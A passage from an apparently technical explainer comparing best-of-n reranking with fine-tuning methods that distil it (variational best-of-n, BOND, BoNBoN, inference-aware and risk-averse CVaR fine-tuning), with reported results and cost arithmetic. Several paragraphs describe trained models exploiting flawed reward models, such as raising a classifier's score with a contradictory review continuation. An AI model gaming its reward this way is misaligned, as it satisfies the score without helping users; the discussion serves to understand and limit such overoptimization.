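where u is a response's score percentile among the reference model's responses. This is the RLHF objective with log u as the reward and η = 1/(n − 1), so a developer can use ordinary reinforcement learning software. As with best-of-n itself, only the order of the scores matters. A larger n requires no extra draws in training, since n only sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model.

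The method must also estimate u, which it does by drawing responses from the reference model and counting how many score lower. In a test on film reviews, 32 draws per prompt took ten minutes on one processor and gave competitive results, though more draws generally helped. The estimate is crude for the highest-scoring responses. A response at the 99th percentile has a 72% chance of beating all 32 draws, which makes it look like the best possible response. A large n magnifies such errors because it gives log u more weight relative to the KL term in the objective.

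BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, combines the two divergences:

½ · KL(π_bon ‖ π) + ½ · KL(π ‖ π_bon)

In summarisation tests, this brought the model close to best-of-n by both measures. Minimising only one measure left the other higher. To avoid drawing many samples per prompt, BOND works in small steps. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already gives best-of-2 responses amounts to best-of-4, and ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. The practical version keeps a slowly updated copy of the model, called the anchor. For each prompt, it draws two responses from the anchor and one from the model in training. It trains the model to imitate the better anchor response, and penalises the model's own response if it scores below both anchor responses.

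The crude penalty is log 16 because this makes it equal −log u on average for a response of median quality (u = ½). Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is (log 16)/4 = log 2, which is −log ½.

With Gemma 7B, BOND gained more reward for a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four KL penalty strengths. Google used BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. Since the reward keeps rising with each round, the developer doesn't have to choose n in advance but still has to decide when to stop. If training runs too long, true reward may already be falling, just as it may when n is too large.

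BoNBoN, a 2024 method by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, trains on the best and worst of n draws. Under best-of-n, the logarithm of π_bon/π_ref is higher for the best draw than for the worst by an average of

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This target is 5.5 for n = 4. (Amini and colleagues print the reciprocal of the sum in their summary of the method.) BoNBoN's loss is the squared difference between the target and the gap under the model being trained, plus a term that trains the model to imitate the best draw.

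### How much of the gain distillation keeps

In the film-review test, Amini and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods by counting how many of the best available trade-offs between reward and KL divergence came from each. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the review was to be positive.

| Method | Share of the best trade-offs, by win rate | Share, by average reward |
|---|---|---|
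| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n itself still did better than all of the fine-tuning methods. For summaries, variational best-of-n came closest to it, clearly beating PPO at low temperatures and roughly matching PPO at high ones. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at low temperatures, and at high temperatures their rewards fell close to or below the original model's.

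In one printed example, a summary of a post by someone stuck in a dull routine, the original model scored 3.1, PPO 4.6, the distilled model 6.8 and best-of-100 9.2, so distillation kept about 60% of best-of-100's gain over the original model. But the best-of-100 summary was twice as long as the distilled one, so part of the difference between them may come from the reward model giving longer summaries higher scores.

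Distillation also removes the limit on rare harms, which best-of-n produces at most n times as often as the reference model. Training has no such limit, because an update that raises the probability of one response can also change the answers to unrelated prompts. A distilled model can exceed the limit even if its KL divergence from best-of-n is small, since rare responses hardly affect the divergence. A developer therefore has to test the distilled model for rare harms, even after testing best-of-n thoroughly.

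The distilled model also generates only one answer per query, so the system can't use a risk budget or a safety filter to choose among answers unless it generates more.

### Training a model to be reranked

The best model for a single draw is not always the best model for reranking. Suppose one method solves 60% of a set of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and nothing in a problem shows which method it needs. A model that always uses the first method is right 60% of the time, which is the best possible result with one attempt, but four attempts and a perfect checker don't improve it. A model that picks a method at random for each attempt is right 50% of the time with one attempt and 94% of the time with four attempts and the same checker.

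Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the first model. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, instead train on the reward of the response that best-of-n selects. If a single draw is correct with probability p and the checker is perfect, the aim is to maximise

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is the chance that a single draw is correct, a small rise in p increases the chance that at least one of n draws is correct by n · (1 − p)^(n−1) times as much. With n = 32, raising p from 1% to 2% increases that chance from 27.5% to 47.6%. Raising p from 50% to 51% adds almost nothing, although both changes improve a single draw by one percentage point. The training therefore gives the most weight to hard problems that the model occasionally solves.

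The method can also train a model to work with an imperfect scorer. The scorer picks the response, but the update depends on the true reward. If the selected response is better than average, the update makes it more likely and makes responses that the scorer would have ranked above it less likely. Over time, the model should produce fewer of the bad responses that the scorer overrates. Training requires a source of true rewards, such as known answers to mathematics problems.

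Chow and colleagues also give a version for when the developer has only expert answers. Normal training raises the probability that the model writes the expert answer. Their version also aims for the expert answer to outscore the model's other draws, so that best-of-n would select it even if the model wrote it only occasionally.

With Gemma 2B on MATH, this kind of training raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 draws rose more, from 60.0% to 67.0%. Even after training, the scorer selected a correct answer on fewer than half of the problems where one was available. A better scorer could have added up to 36 percentage points, far more than the 4 gained from training.

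Chow and colleagues also looked for the best temperature and number of draws for each problem. Easy problems did well at low temperatures with few draws, while hard ones needed higher temperatures and more draws. Adjusting these settings requires no training, so it is a sensible first step.

The drawback is that the trained model depends on its selector. A model that has learned to try varied approaches may give worse single answers, so a service that switches off reranking at busy times could produce lower-quality answers than if it had never trained the model this way.

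### Putting caution into the weights

Fine-tuning can also make a model more cautious. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts reinforcement learning to raise CVaR, the average score over the worst cases. Early in training, the model trains on all its responses to a batch of prompts, so that it learns what good responses look like. The method then gradually drops the highest-scoring responses until the model trains only on the lowest-scoring share, such as the bottom 40%.

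One experiment trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4. Training on a smaller, lower-scoring share of each batch raised both the reward and the perplexity further.

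A higher score did not always mean a better review. One opening called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", and the classifier gave this a high score even though it contradicts the rest of the review. Training on the worst cases can raise a flawed score without improving the text, just as selection can.

The risk level in this method is fixed once training ends. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* makes it adjustable by adding to the model five small sets of weights and a network that mixes them according to the level the operator enters. This adds about 1% to the number of weights and 8% to the training time. The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model, trained at CVaR levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table shows safety scores at levels between those. Higher scores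 are safer, and each is an average over the worst share of the responses to a prompt.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Fixed at 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model did almost as well as separate models. But the model fixed at 10% also scored within 0.1 points of the separate models at every level, so on this test a developer could train one very cautious model instead. An adjustable level is useful if caution makes answers less helpful, but these safety scores do not measure helpfulness. The level made more difference for film reviews. At the 80% level, the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the model fixed at 10% scored 0.79, although both scores varied widely between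 runs.

Writing the desired risk level into the prompt of an untrained model hardly worked, with a score of 0.98 for the worst 20%. The operator therefore needs a model trained to respond to the setting. With reranking, the developer can make a similar choice without training by changing β or τ for each query.

However, the settings control different things. Chaudhary and colleagues define the worst cases as the lowest-scoring responses across many prompts, so their training concentrates on difficult prompts. In the adjustable model, the worst cases are the worst responses to the same prompt. A risk budget measures disagreement among the people who rate a single response. Neither kind of fine-tuning measures that disagreement, so neither can replace the budget.

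A risk budget also applies to each response. A CVaR level entered into a fine-tuned model only changes how likely each response is, so any particular answer can still be bad.

### What each approach depends on

Reranking is easier to reverse than training. If a developer finds that the reward model overrates one kind of bad advice, replacing the reward model changes the next answer. A model trained on the same scores has the flaw in its weights. The developer can return to an earlier version, but that also removes everything useful the model has learned since then.

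Reranking is also easier to adjust to individual users. Different selection rules can pick a short answer for one user and a detailed answer for another from the same 16 candidates. Fine-tuning requires either a separate version of the model for each group of users or training that teaches one model to follow a setting.

Reranking also works when a developer can't change the weights. As Hosseini and colleagues point out, companies offer many leading models only through an interface that returns text. The developer can still draw several responses and score them with a separate model.

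Unlike a fine-tuned model, a reranker needs a separate scorer running for every query. If the scorer goes offline, the service has to stop or return an unselected draw. The developer should decide beforehand which it will do, since an unselected draw may be acceptable for a summary but not for medical advice.

Training works better than reranking when the reference model almost never gives a good response. Training can draw thousands of responses to a problem once, and what the model learns may carry over to similar problems. It can also use answers written by people, which the model might never have produced. Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning remains necessary when the model gives good responses negligible probability.

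The protection from reranking is also easy to lose. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of some set of prompts, and a reranker with a good filter cuts this to 0.1%. Anyone who runs the model without the reranker still gets the 1% rate, including someone who obtains the weights, an employee who calls the model directly, or another product team in the same company. Safety training stays with the weights when someone copies them, although a person who has the weights can retrain them to remove it. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights should therefore judge its safety from single draws.

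### When to use both

Training and reranking work well together when training makes good answers more common and reranking enforces the limits that every response must meet. For example, DARC's near-tie rule still reduced disagreement among raters when the candidates came from models trained with variants of DPO.

Combining reranking with training can also save computation. If a model perfectly imitates best-of-16, drawing four responses from it and choosing the best is equivalent to best-of-64 from the original model. At the prices above, those four draws cost about $0.13 less per query than best-of-64, so $20,000 of training would pay for itself after roughly 150,000 queries.

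By the same arithmetic, if true reward peaks at 16 draws from the original model, adding best-of-4 to the distilled model goes well past the peak, even though four draws look harmless. The developer has to count the selection that training has already done. No simple formula gives that amount for models trained with RLHF or DPO, so the developer has to measure true reward again at each n, using candidates from the trained model.

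Using the same reward model for training and selection makes this problem worse. Training makes responses that the reward model overrates more likely, so more of them appear among the samples, and selection then picks them. This may be one reason adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n gave no significant improvement in WebGPT, where both used the same reward model. Selecting with a separately trained reward model should help, as long as it does not share the first one's errors.

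For a new product, reranking is usually the better way to start. The developer can try several reward models and selection rules on real queries without training anything, and can drop a bad one immediately. Once traffic passes the break-even point and the rule has worked well, the developer can distil it into the weights and still rerank a few draws for the queries where a bad answer would do the most harm.
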